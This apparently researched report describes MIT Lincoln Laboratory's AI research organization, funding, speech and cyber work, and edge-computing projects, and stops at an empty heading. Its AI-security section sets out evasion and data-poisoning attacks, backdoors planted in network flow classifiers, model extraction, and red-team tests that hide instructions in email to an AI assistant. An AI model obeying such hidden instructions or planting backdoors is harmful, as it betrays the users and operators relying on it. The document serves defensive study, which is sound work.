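# How MIT Lincoln Laboratory organizes its artificial intelligence research

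## The Laboratory's structure, leadership and shared resources

MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a research and development center in Lexington, Massachusetts, that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs for the US military. Its staff design and prototype radars, satellites, communication systems, medical devices and software, then hand the results to the armed forces or to companies that can produce them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is part of work across the Laboratory but has no division of its own. One group, in the cyber security division, works on AI security, cyber operations and language. Another, in the intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) division, builds AI for sensors and small computers. ISR means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary or area, largely with sensors. Other teams use AI in medicine, public safety and aviation.

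MIT Lincoln Laboratory began as Project Lincoln. On July 26, 1951, the Air Force, Army and Navy signed a charter for the project, which MIT would manage, to develop the country's first continent-wide air defense system, as Foy and Gaines recount in *Then and now* (2026). By 2025 the Laboratory had a workforce of 4,582, including 441 subcontractors, and 40% of its technical staff held doctorates, according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2025).

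### A research center that may not compete with industry

The Laboratory is legally a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), an organization that a university or nonprofit runs to do research for the US government. Its main customer is the Department of War, as the government has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. The Laboratory takes on development that the government's own laboratories and contractors could not do as effectively. Because it sells no products and, like all FFRDCs, may not compete with industry, the government can also use it as a technical adviser with no commercial stake in its advice. But it depends on government agencies for nearly all its income.

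MIT operates the Laboratory under a prime contract with the US Air Force, on what the contract's parties call a no-loss, no-gain basis, meaning that the university recovers its costs and makes no profit. The current contract runs through March 2030, with an option for five more years and authority for work to continue through 2040. EnvZone's *MIT to Lead $12.2 Billion Contract for DoD Research and Prototyping* (2025), an entry in a commercial database of contract awards, lists its value as $12,213,406,028 and describes it as a sole-source award, meaning that MIT had no competitor. Because it is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, under which the government orders work as needs arise, the sum is better read as a limit than as a budget.

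Work under the contract is divided into programs, each paid for by an agency called its sponsor. A typical program starts from a military need that existing equipment does not meet. Laboratory staff analyze the problem and possible system designs, develop any missing technology, then build a prototype and test it, often in the field. In the last step, called technology transition, they hand the prototype or software to a government program or a company for further development, production or use. About 60% of programs involve prototype engineering.

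An encryption device for military robots took at least four years to go from prototype to production, even though its customer had wanted it from the start. MIT's 2019–20 report on the Laboratory, *Lincoln Laboratory*, describes an architecture and prototype security modules for protecting communication with small unmanned systems. The Defense Department adopted the architecture as a standard in 2022. In 2024 the Laboratory transferred a compact encryption unit, certified by the National Security Agency, to industry for production and for installation in the Navy's radios for ground robots.

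In 2025 the Laboratory made 55 transfers of this kind at the government's direction. By its own count, 77% went into a Department of War program, 60% went to industry for further development or production, and 30% reached operational use. The categories overlap because one piece of software can go to both a company and a military program. Since most transfers did not reach operational use, an AI project described as having transitioned is not necessarily being used by soldiers or analysts. By the Laboratory's count, technology also left through 22 open-source projects, 15 cooperative research agreements with companies and nine commercial actions, such as licenses, in fiscal 2025.

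### From the director to the groups

Melissa Choi has been director since July 1, 2024, when Eric Evans stepped down after 18 years in the post (MIT, 2024). She reports to MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, its provost, Anantha Chandrakasan, and its vice president for research, Ian Waitz. Two assistant directors, Justin Brooke and Marc Viera, oversee research and development, and a third, C. Scott Anderson, oversees operations. Heidi Perry is chief technology officer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's organization page listed the same people in these posts in June 2026. The Laboratory tends to promote its leaders from within. Choi, Brooke and Viera each headed a technical division before joining the Director's Office; Viera headed the ISR division.

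Two outside bodies review the Laboratory's work. The Joint Advisory Committee, made up of senior defense officials, examines the Laboratory's five-year plan and its proposed programs for the coming fiscal year. In 2025 its members included the directors of the Missile Defense Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, and the acting director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's agency for high-risk research. MIT's president appoints a separate Advisory Board, which meets twice a year and reports to the provost. Its chairman is Kent Kresa, a former chief executive of the arms maker Northrop Grumman, and most of its members have held senior posts in the military, government or the defense industry.

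Nine technical divisions, each made up of groups, sit below the Director's Office. The divisions are numbered 2 to 10, and each group's number begins with its division's number, so Group 52 belongs to Division 5 and Group 102 to Division 10. The table lists the division heads from the *2025 Impact Report* and a count of the numbered groups in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Organization of Technical Groups* (2025), a chart dated May 12, 2025.

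| Division | Name | Head | Numbered groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Biotechnology and Human Systems | Edward Wack | 5 |
| 3 | Air, Missile, and Maritime Defense Technology | Katherine Rink | 6 |
| 4 | Homeland Protection and Air Traffic Control | Jennifer Watson | 6 |
| 5 | Cyber Security and Information Sciences | Stephen Rejto | 5 |
| 6 | Communication Systems | Thomas Macdonald | 6 |
| 7 | Engineering | Edwin David | 7 |
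| 8 | Advanced Technology | Daniel Ripin | 5 |
| 9 | Space Systems and Technology | D. Marshall Brenizer | 9 |
| 10 | ISR and Tactical Systems | Christopher Roeser | 7 |

Three of these divisions do much of the AI research that the Laboratory describes publicly. In the cyber division, Marc Zissman is associate head under Rejto, and Jeffrey Gottschalk is assistant head. In the ISR division, Scott Van Broekhoven is associate head and M. Jalal Khan is assistant head. In the biotechnology division, the youngest of the three, Jeffrey Palmer and Christina Rudzinski are assistant heads under Wack. The Laboratory created that division in 2020–21 to bring together work that several groups had been doing separately, according to *Lincoln Laboratory*, MIT's report for that year.

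### Where AI has sat since 2018

The Laboratory has reorganized its AI researchers several times. It first reorganized two existing groups around AI, according to *Lincoln Laboratory*, MIT's report for 2018–19. One became the cyber division's AI Technology and Systems Group, now Group 52, and the other became the ISR division's AI Software Architectures and Algorithms Group.

In the same period the Director's Office asked for a study of AI, focused on what the cyber division could do with it. Researchers from that division wrote the study, and staff from other divisions reviewed it. Roeser, now head of the ISR division, led the review, and the reviewers included Sanjeev Mohindra, who was working on AI for ISR. The study, by Martinez, Malyska and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is the fullest public account of the Laboratory's thinking on AI at the time. It covered narrow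 AI, defined as computer systems that augment human intelligence in particular functions such as perceiving, classifying or reasoning, and largely left aside general AI, a system with broad human-like ability.

The main product of the study was what the authors called an AI canonical architecture, a general plan for a complete AI system that they meant to fit many applications. Its point is that the algorithm is only one component:

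- Data arrive from sensors on satellites, aircraft, ships and undersea craft, and from unstructured sources such as social media.
- A data conditioning step curates this material, because algorithms cannot take it in raw.
- Algorithms, including machine learning, turn the conditioned data into something a person can use.
- In human-machine teaming, people work with the output, and a trained person makes the final decision to act.
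- Modern computing hardware has to run all this fast enough to matter.
- "Robust AI" covers the reasons to trust the system: explainable results, performance measures, testing and verification, physical and cyber security, and compliance with policy, ethics and safety rules.

Martinez and colleagues argued for the last item by sorting applications by how much labeled data is available and how much harm a wrong action would do. Online advertising has plenty of labeled data and low stakes, so a company can automate it. In military and intelligence work, a confident but wrong recommendation can get people killed. For such uses they wanted AI to support human decisions, and they recommended a high level of government investment in robustness. They also noted that six companies (Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and IBM) dominated US research spending on AI, spending far more than the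 defense department could afford. They advised reusing commercial technology wherever possible and investing only where the military's needs differed. That advice still looks sound, given how far commercial models have advanced since. Their timetable was looser, with three research horizons of two years, a further three to four years, and five years or more. They expected systems to move from offering insight into content, to supporting collaboration, to taking account of context.

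In 2019–20, the Laboratory set up a third AI unit, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Group, to develop fundamental AI technology. MIT cited the breadth of the AI programs already under way, the Laboratory's growing collaboration with universities, and the importance of AI to many national needs. The group was to do much of its work with MIT campus researchers, and faculty and students were to join it part-time. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2021 Annual Report* (2022), Evans, then the director, called it "our centralized AI Technology Group" and said its research that year was making AI systems more trustworthy and readier for military missions.

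The central group was still on the Laboratory's organization chart in May 2025, listed as "Artificial Intelligence Technology" with no group number. The same chart shows Group 52 in the cyber division and Group 102, named "Embedded & Open Systems", in the ISR division. By June 2026 the Laboratory's website had a page for an Embedded and AI Systems Group. The new name suggests that Group 102 took in the central group, as does the staff description in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Embedded and AI Systems*, which mentions Laboratory experts and collaborators from the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator, a joint research program of the Air Force, MIT and the Laboratory. The group's subjects include tools for establishing trust in AI and the use of AI in scientific discovery.

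An undated National Academy of Engineering (NAE) biography of Mohindra lists overlapping subjects for the AI Technology Group under Mohindra's leadership: foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks), scientific discovery, systems of several AI agents, and safe and resilient AI. Meanwhile, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's staff biography, *Sanjeev Mohindra*, and the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Dr. Sanjeev Mohindra, MIT Lincoln Laboratory Lead* both list Mohindra as a senior staff member in the ISR and Tactical Systems Division. The latter also names Mohindra as the Laboratory's lead for the AI Accelerator.

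The central group therefore probably moved into the ISR division between May 2025 and June 2026, although neither the group's page nor any of the biographies mentions a merger. Mohindra's listing is weak evidence by itself, because the biographies are undated and Mohindra was already working on AI for ISR when the 2019 study came out. The change in the group's name and the match in subject matter are stronger evidence.

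The AI Software Architectures and Algorithms Group was part of the homeland protection division and had 50 research scientists, according to an undated profile of its leader, Paul Metzger, from the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation. They worked on computer vision for data centers and small drones, on detecting influence operations in text, and on spotting unusual patterns of movement. No group of that name appears on the May 2025 chart, and it is unclear what happened to its staff.

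### Who pays

The Department of War supplied 94% of the Laboratory's funding in 2025, according to the *2025 Impact Report*. Non-military sponsors in recent years have included the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA. Funding for sponsored research was about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2020. The Laboratory worked on 832 programs in 2020–21 and ended fiscal 2025 with 893.

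*Lincoln Laboratory*, a page in MIT's collection of facts about itself, puts the Defense Department's share at 90%, so the two sources' figures are evidently calculated differently. The page also breaks down fiscal 2025 funding by mission area. Air, missile and maritime defense receives 20%, space and communications 18% each, and advanced technology 10%. Tactical systems and biotechnology receive 7% each, cybersecurity 6%, homeland protection 5% and ISR 4%. The remaining 5% goes to an advanced research portfolio and air traffic control.

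This breakdown doesn't list AI separately, and AI's share can't be calculated from the shares it does list. The ISR share pays for radars and aircraft as well as algorithms, and some AI work is counted under other headings, such as missile defense, where the Laboratory uses AI to tell threats from other objects. The two mission areas closest to the main AI groups, cybersecurity and ISR, are small, and together receive half as much as air, missile and maritime defense.

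Sponsored programs pay for work that an agency already wants. The Laboratory's Technology Office funds earlier-stage ideas with separate money from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The Technology Office consults the Department of War about long-term and emerging needs, and Laboratory staff then compete to have their proposals funded. One current project aims to reduce AI's power consumption by replacing transistors with superconducting switches, which have to be kept extremely cold but could in principle cut a chip's power use by a factor of up to 100. The team made its first core chip in 2025 and is still evaluating it.

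The Laboratory traces 30% of its sponsored programs each year to research that began with Technology Office money. It also credits the office's investments with 123 technology transfers from 2021 to 2025. Tracing a program's origins involves judgment, and the Laboratory has not published its method, but the 30% figure indicates that staff bring new subjects into the sponsored work by developing ideas with the office's money until an agency is willing to pay for them.

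### The Supercomputing Center

The Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center belongs to the cyber division but serves the whole Laboratory. Thousands of research staff use its machines, and its data center in Holyoke, Massachusetts, also supports research on the MIT campus. In 2019–20 the center joined MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in founding the AI Accelerator. In 2020–21 the center installed what MIT called the most powerful AI supercomputer at any university in the world. In 2025 an AI supercomputer at the center ranked as the most powerful at a US university.

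The center is also used for work other than training AI models. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked the Laboratory for help against a botnet, a network of hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices that an attacker controls remotely. The FBI needed to know whether a software fix would work on devices with many different kinds of hardware and settings, and testing them one at a time would have been impractical. Laboratory staff used the center to emulate 300 of the devices in software and test fixes on them in parallel. They finished within two weeks, and the FBI then disrupted the botnet in a court-authorized operation.

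Since 2018 the center's staff have also kept the Lincoln AI Computing Survey, which covers the hardware that AI runs on. According to Wahl (2026), in *Supercomputing researchers document evolution of AI hardware*, the survey began when the staff noticed many more AI accelerators, specialized processors that speed up machine learning, appearing in research papers and company announcements, and government sponsors started asking the Laboratory about them. Albert Reuther leads the survey, which is meant to help researchers and government buyers choose a processor that fits their needs, which differ greatly between a data center and a small aircraft.

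Reuther searches news and citations daily for technical articles, company announcements and industry presentations. The main figures the team takes from these are each accelerator's peak performance and peak power. The team then sorts the products by whether they come as a single chip, a card that plugs into a computer, or a complete system. The sorting matters because a chip's power figure leaves out the memory, cooling and other parts that a complete system needs. The survey covers general-purpose processors, graphics processors, chips built for one narrow task, and chips that users can reconfigure.

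The team has published six papers. The first covered 57 accelerators and the latest more than 120. Reuther told Wahl that another five to ten startups win funding and release new products every year, contrary to the expectation that the market would fill up. The survey uses only public data, so it misses some companies that keep their performance and power figures private. Its peak figures show the most a processor can do under ideal conditions. Real programs usually reach less, by an amount that varies with the program, so a buyer can use the survey to shortlist processors but still has to test them on the intended task.

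## The AI Technology and Systems Group: AI security, cyber operations and language

The cyber division, which runs the Supercomputing Center, also contains the AI Technology and Systems Group, or Group 52. The group has more than 70 members and works in three areas: protecting AI systems from attack, using AI in cyber operations, and extracting information from speech, text, images and video. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Group Leader G52* (2026), a job advertisement dated August 25 for a new group leader, is the fullest recent description of the group.

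The leader sets the group's strategy, is responsible for its programs and budget, and proposes where the Laboratory should invest its own research money, particularly in AI security. Much of the job involves dealing with sponsors in the intelligence agencies, the military and DARPA, and maintaining collaborations with the MIT campus and other universities. The Laboratory also wants someone with ties to the leading AI companies, defense startups and large military contractors. Those ties could be delicate, since the group tests AI models and may need the goodwill of the companies that build them to get access. The base salary is $300,000 to $370,000, and the leader must be able to obtain a Secret clearance.

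By early December 2026 the Laboratory did not appear to have named anyone to the post. The vacancy probably arose when Dennis Ross, the previous leader, became an assistant head of the division. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Jeffrey C. Gottschalk*, an undated page on the division's leaders, lists Ross as an assistant head and Gottschalk as division head. The *2025 Impact Report* had listed Stephen Rejto as division head. Ross joined the Laboratory in 2016 and led programs on AI and cyber operations for US Cyber Command, US Transportation Command, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Army and the intelligence agencies, according to an older biography from the Cybersecurity Summit, a conference organizer.

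That biography gives Ross's title as associate group leader, which is out of date. The group still has associate and assistant leaders, but it is unclear who they are. HLTCON's conference biography *Danelle Shah*, also undated, lists Shah as an assistant leader with a background in machine learning and human-machine interaction, but Shah may no longer hold that position.

### From speech research to AI security

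Group 52 was formerly the Human Language Technology Group, according to LLx's *Dr. Charlie Dagli*, a biography of a researcher who joined in 2010. An earlier leader, Joseph Campbell, came to the Laboratory in 2001 after 22 years at the National Security Agency (NSA), according to LittleSis' *Joseph P. Campbell has/had a position (Leader AI Systems Group)*. The NSA collects far more foreign communications than its analysts can listen to, so it has an obvious use for software that can identify a language or a voice.

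The group's web page, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Technology and Systems*, still reflects that history. It begins with recognizing words, languages and speakers, then moves to identifying who wrote a message and its topic. It then describes software that combines speech, text, images and video with records of who communicates with whom, to infer how people are connected and whether they are acting together. The Department of War and law enforcement use this software to find threatening or illegal activity on the ordinary web and the dark web, the part of the internet people reach through anonymizing software. The page covers attacks on AI and AI assurance (producing evidence that a system is reliable and secure enough for its intended use) only near the end, as recent areas of focus.

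The 2026 advertisement reverses the order. It lists AI security first, as "a critical and rapidly expanding focus," followed by cyber operations, which the web page's description does not mention. Speech and language come last, as a "foundational portfolio." The advertisement also adds an AI red team, evaluations of foundation models, and AI agents.

Recruiting notices for more junior posts describe the group similarly. In one, reposted by the job site Expertini, the group claims more than 50 years of experience and says it has greatly expanded into cybersecurity "in recent years." It also describes itself as driving the Laboratory's AI assurance work across the military and the intelligence agencies. Another notice, Serendipath's *AL/ML Programmer*, is for a job at the Laboratory's field site in Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA and US Cyber Command have their headquarters. The programmer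 will work in secure facilities and deal regularly with government sponsors.

None of these documents gives staff numbers or funding for each area. An advertisement for a leadership job describes what an organization hopes to build as well as what it has. The group has shifted toward security, but a large part of it could still work on speech and language.

### Recognizing speakers and languages

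Speaker recognition covers two tasks. In identification, software picks the most likely speaker from a set of known people. In verification, it decides whether a recording matches one claimed person. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on disguising voices, lays out how verification works:

1. During enrollment, each known person provides a speech sample. A neural network turns the sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice, and the system stores it under that person's name.
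2. When a new recording arrives with a claimed identity, the same network computes an embedding for it.
3. The system compares the two embeddings and produces a similarity score. A high score suggests that the same person is speaking in both.

The system then needs a rule for turning the score into a decision. A raw score has no fixed meaning, so developers usually calibrate it, converting it into a likelihood ratio:

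likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the speakers are the same ÷ probability of this score if they are different

The right threshold depends on how common true matches are and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose that one comparison in 100 is a true match, and that missing a match is as bad as declaring a false one. The odds against a match are 99 to 1 before the system analyzes the recording, so it should declare a match only if the likelihood ratio is above 99. If a false match could send police to the wrong house, the threshold should be higher still.

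Language recognition uses similar methods. The software scores each candidate language or dialect, and it can use the scores to choose among them or to make a yes-or-no decision about one. Closely related dialects are hard to tell apart because they share most of their sounds.

Noise interferes with both tasks. An embedding captures the whole recording, including traffic, echoes and distortion from a cheap microphone or poor phone line. Two recordings of the same person can therefore look different if one was made in a quiet office and the other in a moving car, and recordings of two strangers in similar cars can look too similar. A threshold that works on clean recordings will produce too many errors on noisy ones.

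Filtering out noise before identifying the speaker is an incomplete solution because the filter can also remove details that distinguish one voice from another. *UNet-Based Fusion and Exponential Moving Average Adaptation for Noise-Robust Speaker Recognition* (2026) cites methods that optimize the filter and the recognizer together, and others that try to separate noise from the speaker's identity.

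Group 52 has worked on the threshold problem in *A generative approach to condition-aware score calibration for speaker verification* (2023), a paper featured on the group's MIT Lincoln Laboratory page. Ordinary calibration converts every score the same way. The paper's method assumes that each comparison comes from one of several recording conditions, infers the condition from the embeddings without needing labels, and adjusts the conversion to match. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than a single conversion. The method is useful for intercepted or seized audio, because analysts often do not know how it was recorded.

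The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests in this field and has evaluated speaker and language recognition since 1996. It gives all teams the same data and scores their systems in the same way. Laboratory researchers contributed to *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022), which describes a round that tested recognition from sound alone and from sound with video, with an optional track for video alone. *The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* (2023) reports that 16 teams from 21 organizations in 13 countries took part in the next year's language round.

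The speaker series continued in 2024. *CL-UZH submission to the NIST SRE 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Farhadipour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Zurich entry that used Kaldi, a free speech recognition toolkit, and a model already trained on public voice recordings. University teams can now assemble a working system from public parts. Group 52 describes its performance as "world-leading," but its page gives no scores or rankings to support that.

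The group also studies how to tell who wrote a text. *Improving long-text authorship verification via model selection and data tuning* (2023), another paper featured on its page, compared how well four language models could judge whether the same person had written two fan fiction stories. BigBird, which can take in longer passages than most models of its generation, did best. The stories' fictional worlds affected the results most when both stories were by the same author, which suggests that the models relied on subject matter as well as style. This would be a problem for an investigator trying to link an anonymous threat to someone's ordinary posts, because the two are likely to be about different things.

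Other work in this area includes transcription, machine translation, and analysis of social networks and influence operations (organized efforts to sway what people believe).

### AI for cyber operations

Cyber operations include defending computer networks and gaining access to an adversary's. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Group 52's work in this area aims to analyze cyber data and transactions, automate threat detection and vulnerability assessment, and build tools to support operations in cyberspace. The Laboratory describes the work in general terms and does not make clear how much of it is defensive.

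Machine learning is useful here because networks produce far more records than people can read. A classifier trained on labeled examples can pick out suspicious connections and pass them to an analyst. Software can also rank newly found weaknesses by how likely an attacker is to use them. False alarms are the usual difficulty. If a network makes a million connections a day and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts face a thousand false alarms a day.

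The advertisement emphasizes agents in particular. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works toward a goal by choosing an action, running a software tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A defensive agent might investigate an alert by pulling the relevant records, comparing them with known attacks and drafting a report for a person to check.

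*From Texts to Shields* (2025), a survey of language models in cybersecurity, makes the general case for such systems. Security work is still largely manual, slow and expensive. Earlier agents could streamline parts of penetration testing, an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The survey describes agents built on language models as more flexible, and recommends teams of specialized agents on the grounds that no single agent can handle the full complexity of security work. Because agents can act on a mistake before anyone notices it, their permissions matter as much as their accuracy.

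Group 52 works in this area alongside the neighboring Cyber Operations and Analysis Technology Group, listed as Group 57 on MIT Lincoln Laboratory's May 2025 chart. Group 57's aims include giving military cyber operators better tools, measuring the risk that adversaries pose to important missions, and turning cyber data into timely findings, according to the Laboratory's *Cyber Operations and Analysis Technology*. Group 52 seems to supply the AI specialists and Group 57 the operations specialists, but the division is not strict. The Laboratory's *Jaime D. Peña* describes a researcher who moved from Group 57 to Group 52 in 2023 and has worked there on cybersecurity, automated decision support and AI red-teaming.

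The Laboratory has published little about how well Group 52's cyber tools work. The clearest public results in this area come from a network security project at the AI Accelerator, the joint program with the Air Force and MIT. The Laboratory reports that Nvidia and other AI companies have adopted capabilities from the project and that US Cyber Command has built them into its training environment. The Air Force has used them to uncover large-scale spoofing, in which senders disguise where their traffic comes from. The Laboratory does not credit the project to a particular group.

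### AI security and the red team

AI security means protecting AI systems against people who try to deceive, corrupt or exploit them. The advertisement lists two kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, someone changes a trained model's input so that it makes a mistake, for example by altering malicious network traffic until a detector classifies it as harmless. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model's training data, so the model is already faulty when its owner starts using it.

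*Poisoning network flow classifiers* (2023), also featured on the group's page, examined the second danger. A network flow is a summary of a connection, such as how long it lasted and how much data it carried, and security software uses flows to spot malicious traffic. The researchers assumed that an attacker could tamper with some of the training data but could not change its labels or otherwise interfere with training. Even so, the attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a classifier mislabel traffic that contains a chosen pattern. Backdoors worked even when only a very small share of the training data was tampered with, and the researchers found ways to make the tampering harder to notice. The risk is practical because organizations often train such classifiers on traffic from the open internet, some of which attackers control.

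Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues noted that test results can be misleading when a system has learned from poisoned data without anyone noticing. Their paper, *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, was the Laboratory's advice to NIST on managing the risks of AI. It is undated but cites work from 2021, and Ross contributed to it. It also covers attacks that steal information. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the training data, copy the model, or work out whether a particular person's record was used to train it.

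Kratkiewicz and colleagues recommended defenses for each stage of a system's life. Before deployment, developers should check where their data and any borrowed models came from, and set requirements for how well the system must withstand attacks. After deployment, operators should watch for unexplained drops in performance and unusual inputs, such as a methodical series of queries designed to extract information. They should have a plan for taking the system offline or switching to a backup. If they discover poisoning, they may have to clean the data and retrain the model. After an evasion attack, they may be able to strengthen the model by training it on hostile examples.

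Ian Fleischmann, an Army colonel and military fellow at the Laboratory in 2025, studied how the Army would have to change its organizations and policies to protect its AI systems, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

Group 52 runs the Laboratory's AI red team, which tests AI systems by acting as an adversary would. The Laboratory has not published the team's procedures. In general, a red team starts by deciding who might attack a system, what they would want and what access they would have. It then tries to make the system fail in ways that serve those aims, and reports what worked so the owner can fix it. Red teams often test the whole system, not just the model. For instance, if an AI assistant reads incoming email, a tester might hide instructions in a message to see whether the assistant obeys them.

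To make this kind of testing more standardized, Kratkiewicz and colleagues proposed a shared set of common attacks to replace each team's improvised ones, a public catalog of known AI weaknesses like those for ordinary software, and a standard interface through which testing tools could examine a system. They also called for tools to reverse engineer AI systems, partly because companies keep the workings of their models secret. Red teams could use these tools to find AI components that a supplier had not disclosed.

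The group also evaluates models "up to the scale of leading foundation models," according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's advertisement. Testers can count a classifier's errors because it has a fixed set of possible answers, but a foundation model can write almost anything and may answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators therefore have to try many prompts, repeat them, and decide how to score free-form answers. If the model can use tools, they also have to build a safe environment to watch what it does.

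If a developer offers a model only as an online service, testers can usually only send inputs and study outputs. If they have the model's weights, the numbers set in training, they can also examine its internal workings or test whether retraining removes its safeguards, but they need powerful computers to run it. The Laboratory does not say which models the group has evaluated, whether the group had their weights, or whether it used the Supercomputing Center.

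No results from the red team appear to be public. This is understandable, since a detailed report could help an attacker and much of the Laboratory's work for its sponsors is classified. As a result, though, outsiders cannot tell how many systems the team has tested, how serious the weaknesses were, or whether a sponsor has ever delayed or changed a system because of them.

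## AI for sensors, aircraft and military decisions

The ISR and Tactical Systems Division develops AI that has to run on aircraft, drones and other equipment in the field. Its Embedded and AI Systems Group, which probably absorbed the Laboratory's earlier central AI group, designs and prototypes both the AI and the computers that run it. The Laboratory lists four uses for this work: interpreting sensor data, helping people and AI work together, supporting decisions, and letting vehicles carry out missions on their own. The group also applies AI to engineering design, including in a project to get new materials into military use faster.

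The Laboratory's page on the group does not name a leader. According to the Laboratory, the division's head, Christopher Roeser, joined in 2004 and began by analyzing and testing air defenses for an Air Force program on how well aircraft survive them.

### Computing at the tactical edge

The tactical edge means places where forces operate with little power, computing or network connection. A processor on a small drone runs on the same battery as the motors, and the drone has to shed the processor's heat. Weight is just as limited. The Laboratory's low-cost drone interceptor weighs about six pounds and can carry 800 grams of cameras or other sensors, and any extra computer would have to fit within that allowance.

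Sensors often cannot send their data to a distant data center, because their communication links are slow and an enemy may jam them. Processing the data at the sensor reduces the amount that must be sent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says that two space-surveillance sensors it built for Japanese satellites do most of their processing in orbit, which cuts the data they send to the ground by a factor of 1,000.

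The AI model has to be smaller or simpler to fit the hardware. A model with eight billion weights needs 16 gigabytes of memory if each weight is stored in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to four bits cuts that to four gigabytes, but can make the model less accurate. The Embedded and AI Systems Group therefore tries to join projects early, while its engineers can still adapt the algorithm and the hardware to each other.

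### The NorthPole flight test

NorthPole, a commercial AI processor from IBM, stores a model's weights on the chip, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. This saves much of the energy that other processors use to fetch data from separate memory chips. The Laboratory is evaluating NorthPole for tasks such as identifying objects in aerial images.

For the test, Laboratory staff connected NorthPole to the sensors on their Airborne Radar Testbed, a Saab 340B aircraft. The aircraft flew over Joint Base Cape Cod in Massachusetts and collected images with several kinds of sensor, while NorthPole searched the images for test vehicles on the ground. The Laboratory reports that the processor detected the vehicles accurately, kept up with the incoming data, and used "significantly less power" than other commercial AI processors.

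The Laboratory does not list the sensors, though the testbed's name suggests that radar was one of them. IBM's chief scientist, Dharmendra Modha, described the work as sensor fusion, or combining data from different kinds of sensor so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. An ordinary camera captures detail but is little use in cloud or darkness, while radar works in both but its images are harder to interpret.

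The Laboratory's report gives no measured speed or power. It also leaves out how many vehicles NorthPole missed, how many false detections it made, and which processors it was competing against. Even a power figure would need a speed beside it:

energy per image = power ÷ images per second

Suppose one chip draws 20 watts and processes 100 images a second, and another draws 60 watts and processes 600. The first draws less power, but it uses 0.2 joules per image, while the second uses 0.1. The 20-watt chip is better for a drone that collects 100 images a second or fewer. The 60-watt chip is better for an aircraft with a lot of data to process. This difference matters for NorthPole because the Laboratory suggests using the power the chip saves to process more data, or several types at once.

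A flight test measures performance on a real task, which the Laboratory's survey of AI chips cannot do. But vehicles placed by the testers are probably easier to find than ones an enemy has hidden. The Laboratory is now working with military users to validate the processor.

### Simulated missile signatures

In missile defense, a classifier can learn to tell objects apart by their radar signatures, the patterns of echoes they return. A missile's signature depends on its size, shape and materials, and changes as it turns. Developers may have few recordings of a particular enemy missile to train the classifier on, and they have none of a version that no one has fired yet.

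The Laboratory's missile defense division got more data from recent fighting in the Middle East, where Iran and the Houthis have been launching ballistic missiles. Its software processed sensor data on hundreds of missile threats there. Staff then used the data to build a simulator that generates signatures for many possible missile configurations. The laws of physics constrain the simulator, which should keep it from producing echoes that no real object could return. The Laboratory has given the software to the Missile Defense Agency and companies, which can use it to generate large sets of signatures to train and test their classifiers.

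If the same simulator is used to train and test a classifier, and it models a tumbling missile incorrectly, the classifier will learn the mistake and the test will not reveal it. A fairer test would use real recordings that were not used to build the simulator or train the classifier. The Laboratory has not published accuracy figures, and it says the improvement to defense systems is still to come.

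### Calculating a dogfight

The Edge-Compute Differential Game Solver (EDGES) needs no training data. It calculates air-combat maneuvers using differential game theory, the mathematics of contests in which opponents move continuously and react to each other. The Laboratory's Technology Office funds the project.

Such a game starts from an equation of motion:

rate of change of x = f(x, u, v)

Here x describes the situation, including each aircraft's position, speed and heading. The pilot's own controls are u and the opponent's are v. The designer also chooses a score, J, that measures how well the fight is going, such as how long the pilot keeps the opponent in a position to be shot at. The solver then looks for the controls that produce the best score against an opponent who is trying to make it as low as possible:

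best guaranteed score = maximum over u of the minimum over v of J

The difficulty is the number of possible situations. If each variable can take ten values, six variables give a million combinations and 12 give a trillion. A realistic model of two fighters needs at least 12 variables. EDGES solves for the best action in the current situation, then solves again as the opponent maneuvers. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it can produce a decision in a fraction of a second on an aircraft's own computer.

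In 2025 EDGES solved simulated maneuvers between two F-16 fighters, which the Laboratory calls one of the most complex problems anyone has tackled with game theory. The Laboratory also plans to use EDGES against drone swarms and for maneuvering satellites. It does not say whether EDGES has been tested against a human pilot or an AI pilot that learned from data. AI pilots that learned from data are further along, and the Air Force's X-62A test aircraft demonstrated the first AI-piloted dogfight in 2024.

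The Laboratory justifies EDGES by arguing that machine learning needs huge amounts of training data and can behave in ways no one can explain. With EDGES, an engineer can check the equations and the score to see why it chose a turn. Its weakness is that it depends on an accurate model of the opponent. The US military knows exactly how an F-16 flies, but has to estimate how an enemy's newest fighter does. An opponent may also have a different goal from the one in the equations, such as luring the aircraft toward a missile battery.

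The speed of EDGES is also hard to reconcile with the Laboratory's 2019 study of AI, in which a trained person made the final decision to act, because nobody can approve each maneuver when there are several a second. A person would instead have to authorize the fight beforehand, set limits on it, and be able to call it off. The Laboratory's description of EDGES does not explain how this would work.

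### The Tactical Autonomy Group

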